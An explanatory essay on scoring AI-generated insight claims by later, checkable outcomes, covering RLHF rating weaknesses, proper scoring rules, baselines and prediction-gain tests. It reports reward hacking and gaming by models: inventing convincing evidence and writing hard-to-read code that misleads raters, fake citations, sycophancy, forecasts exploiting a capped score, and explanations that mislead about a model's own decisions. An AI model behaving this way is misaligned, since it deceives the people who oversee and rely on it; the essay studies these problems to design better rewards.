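# Scoring claimed insights by later, checkable outcomes

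## Insight rewards and the weakness of human ratings

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate text by predicting the next word across a very large amount of writing. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. If the task is arithmetic or programming, a script can compute the reward by comparing the result with a known answer or running the code. No such script exists for much of what people ask of a language model, so developers ask people to judge the answers instead.

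Explanations belong to this harder group. An insight claim is a statement that someone offers as an explanation of some data or phenomenon, such as why sales fell in one region or why a drug that works in mice fails in people. A developer who wants a system to produce better insight claims needs a signal that is higher for better claims. Any such signal is an insight reward, whether the developer uses it to train the model or only to pick the best of many drafts afterwards. Readers' ratings of how insightful a claim is are the most obvious choice, but they measure readers' reactions, and a claim can get a good reaction without telling readers anything.

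### How a rating becomes a reward

Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one of the main ways that makers of language models align them, and notes the long-standing worry about what happens when the models are smarter than the people giving the feedback. The usual procedure starts with people who see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the standard assumption is that

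$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

so that training the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices are likely. The language model then practises against $r$, which is far cheaper than a person's attention. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) another language model makes the choices in place of the people, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. Either kind of reader is a rater.

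The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the reward only as far as the raters noticed it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. $R^*$ is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, and establishing it may take experts without a time limit. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of an ordinary rater in a hurry, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is an automatic imitation of that verdict. Training raises $R^{\text{train}}$, but whether $R^*$ also rises is an empirical question.

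Reward hacking occurs when a model raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of an answer that looks sourced but is not. Raters can tell the difference only by looking up the citations, a laborious step that preference collection leaves out. Flattery can also raise the reward, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can tilt the reward towards agreement with users, including with their misconceptions. Using a model as the rater does not remove the problem, which is the starting point of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

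### Explanations that satisfy and say nothing

The form of reward hacking peculiar to insight is the empty explanation, which satisfies readers but leaves them no better able to predict or act. Suppose a library's loans fell by a tenth this spring. One person explains that borrowing declined as patterns of community engagement shifted, and another that the Sunday bus no longer stops outside. If the bus is the cause, loans should have fallen mostly on Sundays and not at branches on other routes, and they should recover when the bus returns. The engagement explanation is consistent with any pattern over the week and any figure for next spring. The bus explanation may be wrong, but readers can find that out by checking its predictions. An empty explanation is in one respect worse than a false one, because no later event exposes it.

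*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws charts from a table of data, writes a short insight about each chart and has a language model rate the result. Gan and colleagues tried three model raters, each of which scores several traits from 0 to 100 and averages the scores. The lenient rater scores readability, relevance to the chart and agreement with the direction of the trend, so an empty explanation can get full marks. The harshest scores correctness, traceability to the chart, depth and a "so-what" quality, meaning that the insight offers a next step, a conditional prediction or a concrete threshold. Gan and colleagues adopted the harshest rater because its rankings came closest to those of four experienced annotators. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's τ on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.55 on a dataset of visualisation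 papers and 0.65 on one of medical insurance, though these figures are based on a handful of reports.

The harsh rater is clearly the better instrument, but it is given only the chart and the text. It scores a prediction when it is written, and nobody checks later whether it came true. The instructions to the system that writes the insights also ask for a plausible mechanism in hedged wording and suggest the phrase "may reflect". One report, which had the median score in its group (58.3), describes a count of publications that rose until 2004, levelled off, and rose again to a peak in 2020. It proposes that the pattern "may reflect periodic cycles in funding, attention, or major discoveries within the field". This explanation is circular and adds nothing to what the chart already shows. The report also recommends that institutions prepare grant proposals ahead of the next growth phase, but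 it gives no date for that phase.

Longer insights also scored higher. Gan and colleagues suppose that length brings context and clearer reasoning, which may be true. More awkwardly, the harsh rater and the annotators agreed less on how to rank reports as scores rose. The correlation between their rankings was τ = 0.70 among low-scoring reports, 0.30 among middling ones and −0.15 among the top scorers. The annotators also barely agreed with one another about the top scorers, and Gan and colleagues conclude that the best reports were about equally strong. They may be right, but any optimisation against the score will push a system towards the top of the scale, where a higher score didn't indicate which report people would prefer.

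### What raters approved after training

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on whether ratings reward persuasion. The experiment is now dated, since its models had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. They chose two tasks where they could check correctness without asking the raters. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or word-pieces, on average) and writes an argument for its choice. In APPS, a programming benchmark, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes every test for the problem (34 on average).

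Wen and colleagues ran RLHF twice for QuALITY. They first used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and then one that learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two models. No large set of human verdicts existed for APPS, so they observed their raters, saw that the raters mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, and set the reward to 1 whenever a program passed the problem's two easiest tests.

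Wen and colleagues then sampled 250 questions per task and showed human raters outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. Thirty-five freelancers judged the QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code and write their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

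| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reprints the result, gives a change of −1.8 points for the general reward on QuALITY. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on APPS. Reduced effort by the raters does not explain the rise. The freelancers used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against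 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The change was in the text. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled flow, so the students gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test the student had written but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for raters to find the fault.

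*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) has since cast doubt on these results. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that on QuALITY the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only a truncated story, cut so short that in 86–88% of cases, by GPT-4o's assessment, it lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training in those cases could only teach the model to sound right. Chandna and colleagues then repaired the general-reward setting, switched to a newer model and had it argue before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the hacking did not return. The original effect is therefore fragile, and nobody has fully isolated the reasons.

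The critics re-ran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the APPS inputs were also truncated, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, concedes that this probably does not explain most of the programming effect. In a reply on the same page, Wen's team argues that truncation is common in training software and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read a long article.

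In their critique, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that production systems tuned on users' reactions have done so. Their critique reduces confidence only in the size of the effect under ordinary training. It also suggests that ratings work when the rater can check the answer against the material. For a reading-comprehension question, the rater can be given the story. But much of the material needed to check an insight claim, such as next spring's loans or the result from a second laboratory, does not exist yet, so giving the rater more time would not supply it.

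An appendix to the original paper bears even more closely on insight. Wen and colleagues took the raters out of the reward and trained on $R^*$, which rewarded the QuALITY model if and only if its answer was correct and the APPS model if and only if its program passed every test. They then showed raters outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, and wrong outputs misled people much less often than after training on $R^{\text{train}}$. On programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated. On QuALITY, the explanations stayed unconvincing, and raters often marked themselves unsure despite the better answers. The reward had depended only on the choice between A and B, so training did not select for better arguments. Checking the answer does not by itself produce a good explanation, so a reward for insight needs an outcome that depends on what the explanation says.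 Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this experiment, so it has had less scrutiny than the main result.

### How persuasive models are now

Current models are much more persuasive than a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. They measured how far each listener's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted about something neutral. AI shifted agreement by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. The change in attitudes mostly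 wore off. Among people the team reached again five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This makes the results somewhat less worrying for politics, but it doesn't help with training, where raters give their ratings within minutes.

Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12 and its lead over coached debaters disappeared. Listeners hardly noticed inaccuracy, as the share of false claims had a correlation of 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were.

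Asking people to rate insight is nearly the same as asking them "How much did you learn?" The listeners were survey participants talking about policy, not analysts reading an explanation of data, and a paid expert would presumably catch more. Still, a reward based on answers like theirs would favour volume, much as the model rater in the chart study favoured length.

Expert raters can also misjudge ideas they have seen only on paper. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out research ideas that specialists had already rated, about half from a 2024 model and half from people. Beforehand, the AI ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness on a ten-point scale, and the human ideas scored 4.83. Once reviewers could see results, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. With only 43 projects, that final difference is not statistically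 significant, but the AI scores fell significantly more than the human scores. The model is too old for this to count against present systems' ideas, but the result does count against the earlier ratings, because both sets of reviewers came from a similar pool of experts and used a similar form.

### The case for ratings

Si and colleagues also show why people still use ratings. Carrying out an idea took 103 hours on average and cost about $2,660 before computing, at $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus. Reviewing the finished project took under an hour and paid $50. Reinforcement learning requires quick scores for a great many outputs, which a reward model can provide but a test that depends on next year's data cannot.

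The stronger argument for human ratings is that they can cover the many worthwhile explanations that can't be checked against later outcomes, such as why a particular war broke out when it did, what the last line of a poem does, or whether two definitions of fairness rest on the same idea. A system rewarded only for claims with checkable consequences would learn to avoid such questions or replace them with duller ones. Wen and colleagues criticize human ratings but acknowledge that such ratings remain standard for lack of alternatives.

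Ratings still carry information. The harsh rater in the chart study agreed well with people about which of the weak reports were worst, and in the repaired QuALITY run a reward model trained on general preferences was enough to raise accuracy by 23 points. Ratings seem good at filtering out bad work but poor at ranking the rest, particularly when the rater cannot check the claim. They are therefore a reasonable first filter, provided they are followed by a check that does not depend on the reader's impression.

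The natural candidate for an insight reward is an outcome check, which compares a claim with an event or dataset that its author could not see or influence when making it. The check must meet some conditions to be fair. Four tests are meant to score a claim by what follows from it. One gives readers the explanation and measures whether they predict new cases better with it than without it. Another counts the bits needed to state the explanation and then the data, and checks whether a short description also predicts data that its author never saw. Replication tests the same claim again on new data. In adversarial critique, an opponent attacks the claim and a judge decides whether it stands.

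## What makes a later outcome a fair test of an insight

A ten-week online course, invented for illustration, shows what an outcome check has to get right. Of the 1,000 pupils who start the course, 600 finish. The school wants to know why the other 400 dropped out, and it receives four insight claims:

1. Completion reflects a match between a pupil's rhythm and readiness.
2. Pupils who are still active in week nine usually finish.
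3. Morning study keeps pupils on the course, since those who log in before noon drop out less often.
4. Missing session two causes pupils to drop out.

Claim 1 explains nothing, because the only way to tell which pupils have the right rhythm and readiness is to see who finished. Claim 2 is true but trivial, because a pupil who is active in week nine has nearly finished. Claim 3 predicts well but is wrong about the cause. Pupils log in early when a parent supervises them, and the supervision keeps them going, so moving an unsupervised pupil's lessons to the morning would not help. Claim 4 is right. Of the 300 pupils who missed session two, 60 finished (20%), compared with 540 of the 700 who attended it (77%).

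### Conditions for a fair check

The author has to state the claim before anyone knows the outcome. An author who can wait until the end of the course can search the records for something that fits. Suppose the school stores 100 facts about each pupil that have nothing to do with finishing. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will appear related to finishing anyway, and the author can write an explanation around the best one. The wording also has to be precise from the start. If claim 4 said only that missing "an early session" does harm, its author could decide afterwards that "early" meant session two or session three, whichever showed the bigger gap.

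With a language model, the date of writing isn't enough, because the outcome may already be in its training text or in the articles it looks up. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, address the second problem when they train a model to forecast news events, by setting a cutoff date for each question and supplying only news from before it. For example, when the model forecasts whether the US government would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026, it sees only articles up to January 15. The answer comes from later articles.

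The author must also have no influence over the outcome. Suppose a tutor proposes claim 4 and then stops phoning pupils who missed session two, because they seem unlikely to stay. More of them drop out as a result, and the claim scores better than it deserves.

Betting markets show that people can influence the outcomes being bet on. In April 2026 a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings settled bets on the platform Polymarket, recorded two sudden evening spikes. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that successful bets on the two days paid $14,000 and $20,000, and that the French weather service complained to the police of tampering. On the second evening the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to *France probes weather data glitch after surge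 in Polymarket bets* (The Straits Times). Nobody had confirmed the cause when these reports appeared. People can also influence some outcomes without tampering. *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes how the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended an October 2025 earnings call by reciting words that people had bet he would say. The market on those words was worth $84,000.

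A score also needs a baseline, which is the score a forecaster would get without the claim. If the school just counts correct predictions, someone who knows only the usual completion rate can predict that every pupil will finish and be right 600 times in 1,000.

The scorer must be independent of the person who made the claim. If whoever made claim 1 decides after the course which pupils had matching rhythm and readiness, he can put the 600 finishers in one group and the 400 dropouts in the other, and the claim will be right about every pupil. A milder version of this problem can arise when one language model writes the claims and a closely related model scores them. Turtel and colleagues use a separate resolver that determines from the later articles whether the event happened, without access to the forecast or its reasoning.

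### Scoring probabilities

Claim 4 supports only a probability of finishing for each pupil, 0.20 for those who missed session two and 0.77 for the rest, so the school needs a rule for scoring probabilities against events that either happen or don't. One obvious rule rewards exaggeration. It gives $p$ points if the pupil finishes and $1-p$ if the pupil drops out, where $p$ is the reported probability of finishing. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.75 expects 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 points from reporting it, but 0.75 points from reporting a probability of 1.

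A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. It gives forecasters the logarithm of whatever probability they assigned to the thing that happened. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ therefore expects

$$q \log_2 p + (1-q)\log_2(1-p)$$

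The slope of this expression with respect to $p$ is proportional to $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is positive below $p = q$, zero at $p = q$ and negative above it, so a forecaster does best only by reporting honestly. Several other rules share this property, but under mild conditions the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule that is also local, as *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (2026) notes. A local rule depends only on the probability given to what occurred, not on how the forecaster divided the rest among the other outcomes.

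With base-2 logarithms, the difference between two scores comes out in bits. Suppose a forecaster gives a pupil a 0.60 chance of finishing, reads an explanation and moves to 0.75. If the pupil finishes, the explanation earns

$$\log_2(0.75/0.60) \approx 0.32 \text{ bits}$$

If the pupil drops out, the explanation loses about 0.68 bits, because the forecaster's probability for that outcome had fallen from 0.40 to 0.25. If pupils of this kind really do finish 75% of the time, the explanation gains an average of 0.07 bits per pupil. If they finish only 60% of the time, as the forecaster first thought, it loses an average of 0.08 bits. An explanation that only makes readers more confident therefore lowers its author's score on average, though it may well raise a rating for insightfulness.

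Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) points out. A single such event would outweigh any number of earlier successes. Developers therefore cap the penalty, which slightly weakens the incentive for forecasters to report their beliefs honestly.

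*AlphaBet* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for forecasting agents, shows that a score can favor dishonest forecasts if it treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. If an event with a true probability of 0.0005 happens, a forecaster who reported that probability and one who reported zero get the same penalty. If it doesn't happen, the honest forecaster scores slightly lower, because 0.9995 is less than 1. Reporting zero therefore gives a better expected score. With this cutoff, the distortion affects only events with a probability below roughly 3 in 1,000, so it would hardly matter for the course, but it could matter for forecasts of rare disasters.

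Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, using five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards. They trained on 7,076 questions and tested on 965 others. With the logarithmic reward, the average score (in natural logarithms) improved from −0.559 to −0.513. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.110 to 0.043. Results with the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, were about as good. Most rules had only one training run, so the small differences between them may be noise.

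The reward in that experiment depended only on the final probability, not on the reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers left a reading-comprehension model's arguments unconvincing, and a forecasting reward could have the same defect because it rewards knowing what will happen. An insight reward has to isolate the explanation's own contribution, which requires a baseline.

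### What the baseline should contain

Subtracting a baseline score preserves the incentive for honesty, since forecasters can't change the baseline by changing their reports. Dividing by something that depends on the reports can distort that incentive. Turtel and colleagues compare each forecast with the average of eight forecasts the model makes for the same question. They avoid the common next step of dividing by the spread of the eight scores, because the size of the reward would then depend on how much the forecasts differed.

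If the baseline probability is $b$ and the true probability is $q$, an honest and well-informed forecaster can expect to beat the baseline by

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{b} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-b}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. It is zero when $q = b$ and positive otherwise, so the reward goes only to forecasts that differ from the baseline. Weather forecasters often use the event's long-run frequency, which they call climatology, as the baseline, and *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) measures one of its scores against it.

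Even a baseline this simple can change how a result looks. In Turtel and colleagues' training questions, 27% of the events happened. Based on their figures, a forecaster who answered 0.27 to every test question would have scored about −0.598. The untrained model scored only 0.04 higher, and training with the logarithmic reward roughly doubled that lead to 0.085. The improvement is substantial, but a forecaster could have achieved most of the score without reading the questions.

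Climatology is too weak a baseline for claim 2. Suppose that 95% of the pupils active in week nine finish. Measured against the overall rate of 0.60, a forecaster who uses claim 2 scores log2(0.95/0.60), about 0.66 bits, for each of them who finishes. That is twice the score in the earlier example, although teachers don't need the claim, because they can see the week-nine register and would have forecast 0.95 anyway. With their forecast as the baseline, the claim scores log2(0.95/0.95), which is zero.

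The baseline can also be too high. The register for session two was already in the school's records, and a statistician with enough time could have found the pattern behind claim 4. If the baseline were the best forecast the records allow, claim 4 would earn nothing either, even though nobody had noticed the pattern. The fairer baseline is the forecast people would have made at the time without the claim. Learning what they would have forecast means asking them before they have read the explanation, which costs money.

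### What an explanation is worth to a decision

A school has no direct use for bits. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by the improvement it brings to a defined decision. They are concerned with explanations of an AI model's predictions, but their definitions apply more widely. A decision consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state and a utility for each combination of action and state. The value of some information $V$ is

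$$\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

Here $R_V$ is the expected utility of an ideal reasoner who sees $V$ and then picks the best action, and $R_\varnothing$ is the same reasoner's expected utility when they know only the prior probabilities.

Suppose the school can assign a tutor to any pupil. Assigning one is worth 1 if the pupil would otherwise drop out and 0 if the pupil would have finished anyway. Keeping the tutor for other work is worth 0.5. If the school knows only that 40% of pupils drop out, it expects 0.4 from each tutor it assigns, so it should keep them all for other work, which gives $R_\varnothing = 0.5$. Once it knows about session two, it should assign tutors to the 300 pupils who missed it, 80% of whom would drop out. Its expected utility is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, so the information is worth 0.09 per pupil. But if the tutors' other work were worth 0.85, the school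 would assign no tutors in either case, and the information would be worth nothing.

Whether anyone finds out that claim 3 has the wrong cause also depends on which decision is used to test it. Pupils who log in during the morning are likely to finish, so the claim helps the school decide whom to tutor. It fails only when the school is deciding whether to move everyone's lessons to the morning.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed entirely from information the reader already has cannot help an ideal reasoner, who would have extracted everything useful without it. Such explanations help people because people are not ideal reasoners. The framework therefore has three measures: the most an ideal reasoner could gain from the available information, how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided, and how much people actually improve when they get the explanation.

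Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two older experiments with these measures. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, a task they did badly unaided. Heatmaps that highlighted the words behind an AI model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations added almost no information to people's own judgments, so a pilot without explanations could have predicted the disappointing result. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI.

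In the hotel experiment, heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap with those for the genuine heatmaps. Random highlighting explains nothing, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps closer attention to the text. A reward based on comparing the decisions of readers who have an explanation with those of readers who have none would credit the explanation with this effect. Giving the comparison group an empty explanation of the same length, like a placebo in a drug trial, would remove most of the effect from the score.

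The main objection to the decision-theoretic view is that much understanding doesn't yet inform any decision. A teacher who works out why missing one session does so much damage may use the idea years later, on a course that nobody has designed yet. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also values explanations by their use to a listener, but it accepts that the speaker usually can't list the decisions the listener will face, as with many scientific explanations. It proposes a generic substitute, a "manipulation game", on the assumption that people who ask why something happened have some use for causal information about it. Scoring by this game would favour claim 4 over claim 3, which a test of prediction alone might not.

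Guo and colleagues instead score the information under a range of proper scoring rules and look at the worst case. A researcher can do this without knowing the decision, because any utility function can be turned into an equivalent proper scoring rule. If one explanation beats another under all of them, it is more informative whatever the decision turns out to be. For a researcher who wants a single rule and has no particular decision in mind, the logarithmic score is a reasonable choice, because it responds to changes in probability anywhere between 0 and 1, not just around the threshold for one action.

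Both answers widen the range of decisions, but the second still requires a state of the world that somebody can eventually observe. The objection therefore still holds for explanations with no checkable consequences, such as an interpretation of a poem.

### A hard case: matching a later paper

Scientific insights seem to offer a convenient outcome, since later papers show which ideas researchers went on to have. He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, turned this into a reward. They give a model summaries of two "parent" papers and ask for the core insight of a later paper that built on both. The reward is

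$$r(\hat{y}) = \text{similarity}(\hat{y}, y^*)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's insight and $y^*$ is the one extracted from the later paper. Another language model judges the similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or 4 means that the two share a topic but not the insight, 5 or 6 that they overlap but differ in at least one core mechanism or in their assumptions, and 7 or 8 that they match with minor differences. The judge's instructions also tell it to mark down vague generalisations, which should count against anything like claim 1. Unlike a forecasting reward, this one depends on what the explanation says.

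He-Yueya and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,335 examples from language-processing papers that appeared before July 2023, and tested it on 7,504 later papers from many fields. To limit reward hacking, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge during training and Gemini 3 Pro in the main evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit the first judge's quirks would not automatically benefit with the second.

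The average score rose from 4.75 to 5.97 after training. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.43 when it attempted the task itself. Judges from outside the Gemini family also ranked the trained model first. Two doctoral students scored 30 pairs of insights, and the trained model's insight was closer to the published one in 89.7% of the pairs that were not ties. The gain in similarity is probably real, but at 5.97, the typical answer still misses something central.

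The judges are not fully separate, because both helped produce the targets they compared answers with. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each later paper, picked its two parents and explained how the paper combined them, and Gemini 3 Pro rewrote that explanation as the target insight. Any shared preference about what an insight should sound like could therefore carry over from training to evaluation. The instructions also allowed the target to be a technique or design choice instead of the paper's main idea. The outside judges and the students reduce the worry about biased scoring, but they compared answers with the same targets.

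The test also benefits from hindsight, because a model with access to the later paper chose the two parent papers. A scientist in 2023 would not have known which two to combine. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the choice of parents as a separate problem. The July 2023 split also applies only to the training they added. Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, so its original training data may include some of the test papers, but the version without the added training has the same advantage.

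Repairing all of this would still leave a deeper problem. The judge compares mechanisms, causal logic and contributions, but no step checks whether the published insight is true. He-Yueya and colleagues kept only papers with at least two citations and, where several papers shared the same parents, only the most cited one. Citations measure attention, which a mistaken paper can also attract. In one example they single out, the trained model generated the idea that gates on a language model's attention may affect how well reinforcement learning concentrates on useful lines of reasoning. They call this interaction highly plausible but report no experiment on it.

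Suppose that next year a journal publishes a paper that recommends morning study based on the course's log-in records. A model that had proposed claim 3 would score 9 or 10, while one that had proposed claim 4, which is true, would score perhaps 3 or 4 for being on the same topic. The reward measures whether researchers will publish an idea, and a later paper is a fair test of that. But the course question is why pupils drop out, and an answer to it should be tested against what happens to other pupils.

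Later papers could still be useful if the scorer used their results and ignored their wording. The scorer would hide the findings, show the proposed insight to one group of readers, and check whether that group predicted the findings better than a group without it. A true insight that the authors never thought of could then earn a reward if it was relevant to what they measured. This check would be only as reliable as the paper's experiments.

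## Better predictions by readers of the explanation

A scorer doesn't have to wait for a published paper to compare readers who have an explanation with readers who don't. The comparison requires only an outcome that readers can forecast. For the online course, the obvious outcome is whether next year's pupils finish.

### How the score works

The author puts the claim in writing. The scorer then collects new cases that the author has not seen, each with a description for the raters and an outcome that the scorer keeps from them. The test has three steps:

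1. Raters predict the outcome of each case from its description alone.
2. Raters read the explanation and predict the same cases again.
3. The scorer compares both sets of predictions with the outcomes.

The score is the prediction gain, which is raters' accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it:

$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose 1,000 new pupils take the course and behave just as this year's did. Raters get each pupil's record for the first three weeks, including attendance. Without an explanation, they know only that most pupils finish, so they predict that everyone will, and they are right for 600 pupils. After reading claim 4, that missing session two causes pupils to drop out, they predict that the 300 pupils who missed it will drop out and that the other 700 will finish. They are right for 240 of the 300 and 540 of the 700, or 780 pupils in all.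 Accuracy rises by 18 points, from 60% to 78%.

If raters had been right 90% of the time to begin with, no explanation could have gained 18 points. The normalized gain allows for this by dividing by the room for improvement:

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.45$$

Claim 4 therefore removes 45% of the errors that raters would otherwise make. A normalized gain of 1 means raters get every case right, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means raters did better without it. The measure becomes unstable when raters are already right almost every time without the explanation. If they start at 98%, a chance difference of one percentage point in their accuracy changes the normalized gain by 0.5.

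Neither claim gets any credit. Claim 1 attributes completion to a match between a pupil's rhythm and readiness, but raters can't find either in the record, so they still predict that everyone will finish. Claim 2 is about pupils still active in week nine. Raters can't apply it to records that stop at week three, and if the records ran to week nine, they would have used the register even without the claim. Even if a rater finds claim 1 profound, it gets credit only if it changes the rater's prediction and the new prediction is right.

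Testing more cases gives a more precise estimate of the gain. If claim 4 is right, a test on 100 new pupils would usually show a gain of 8 to 28 points, and a test on 1,000 pupils a gain of 15 to 21. People who see a case twice may also improve because they have thought about it for longer. A scorer with enough people can avoid this by using two separate groups and giving the comparison group an uninformative text of the same length, since even random highlighting helped the readers of hotel reviews. With a model rater, the scorer can start a fresh conversation for each prediction.

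Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If an explanation rightly raises raters' estimate of a pupil's chance of finishing from 60% to 75%, their yes-or-no prediction stays the same and the explanation gets no credit. Asking raters for probabilities and applying a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score, solves this. By that score, claim 4 improves predictions by about 0.21 bits per pupil.

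### Predicting a model's next answer

Most recent work with this score examines whether a language model's explanations of its answers reflect how it produced those answers, which is a narrower question than insight into the world. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

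In the test, a model might read a patient's record, decide whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the record, the decision and another patient's record from the same dataset, which differs from the first in at most two features. It predicts the first model's decision about the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Earlier studies often altered the questions instead, for instance by inserting random words, which could produce patient records that make no medical sense.

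Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets. The datasets covered medical conditions, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five smaller or cheaper models served as predictors. Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, so the most useful explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Across subjects, it ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

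These averages hide some harmful explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, and 5% to 15% of explanations did so, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. A person rating the original explanation would probably have approved of it, since the principle is familiar and fits the decision, and the fault appeared only when somebody used the explanation to predict another decision.

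Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models to estimate the highest possible normalized gain for each. The estimate was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with a measured gain of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the explanations or from how the predictors used them.

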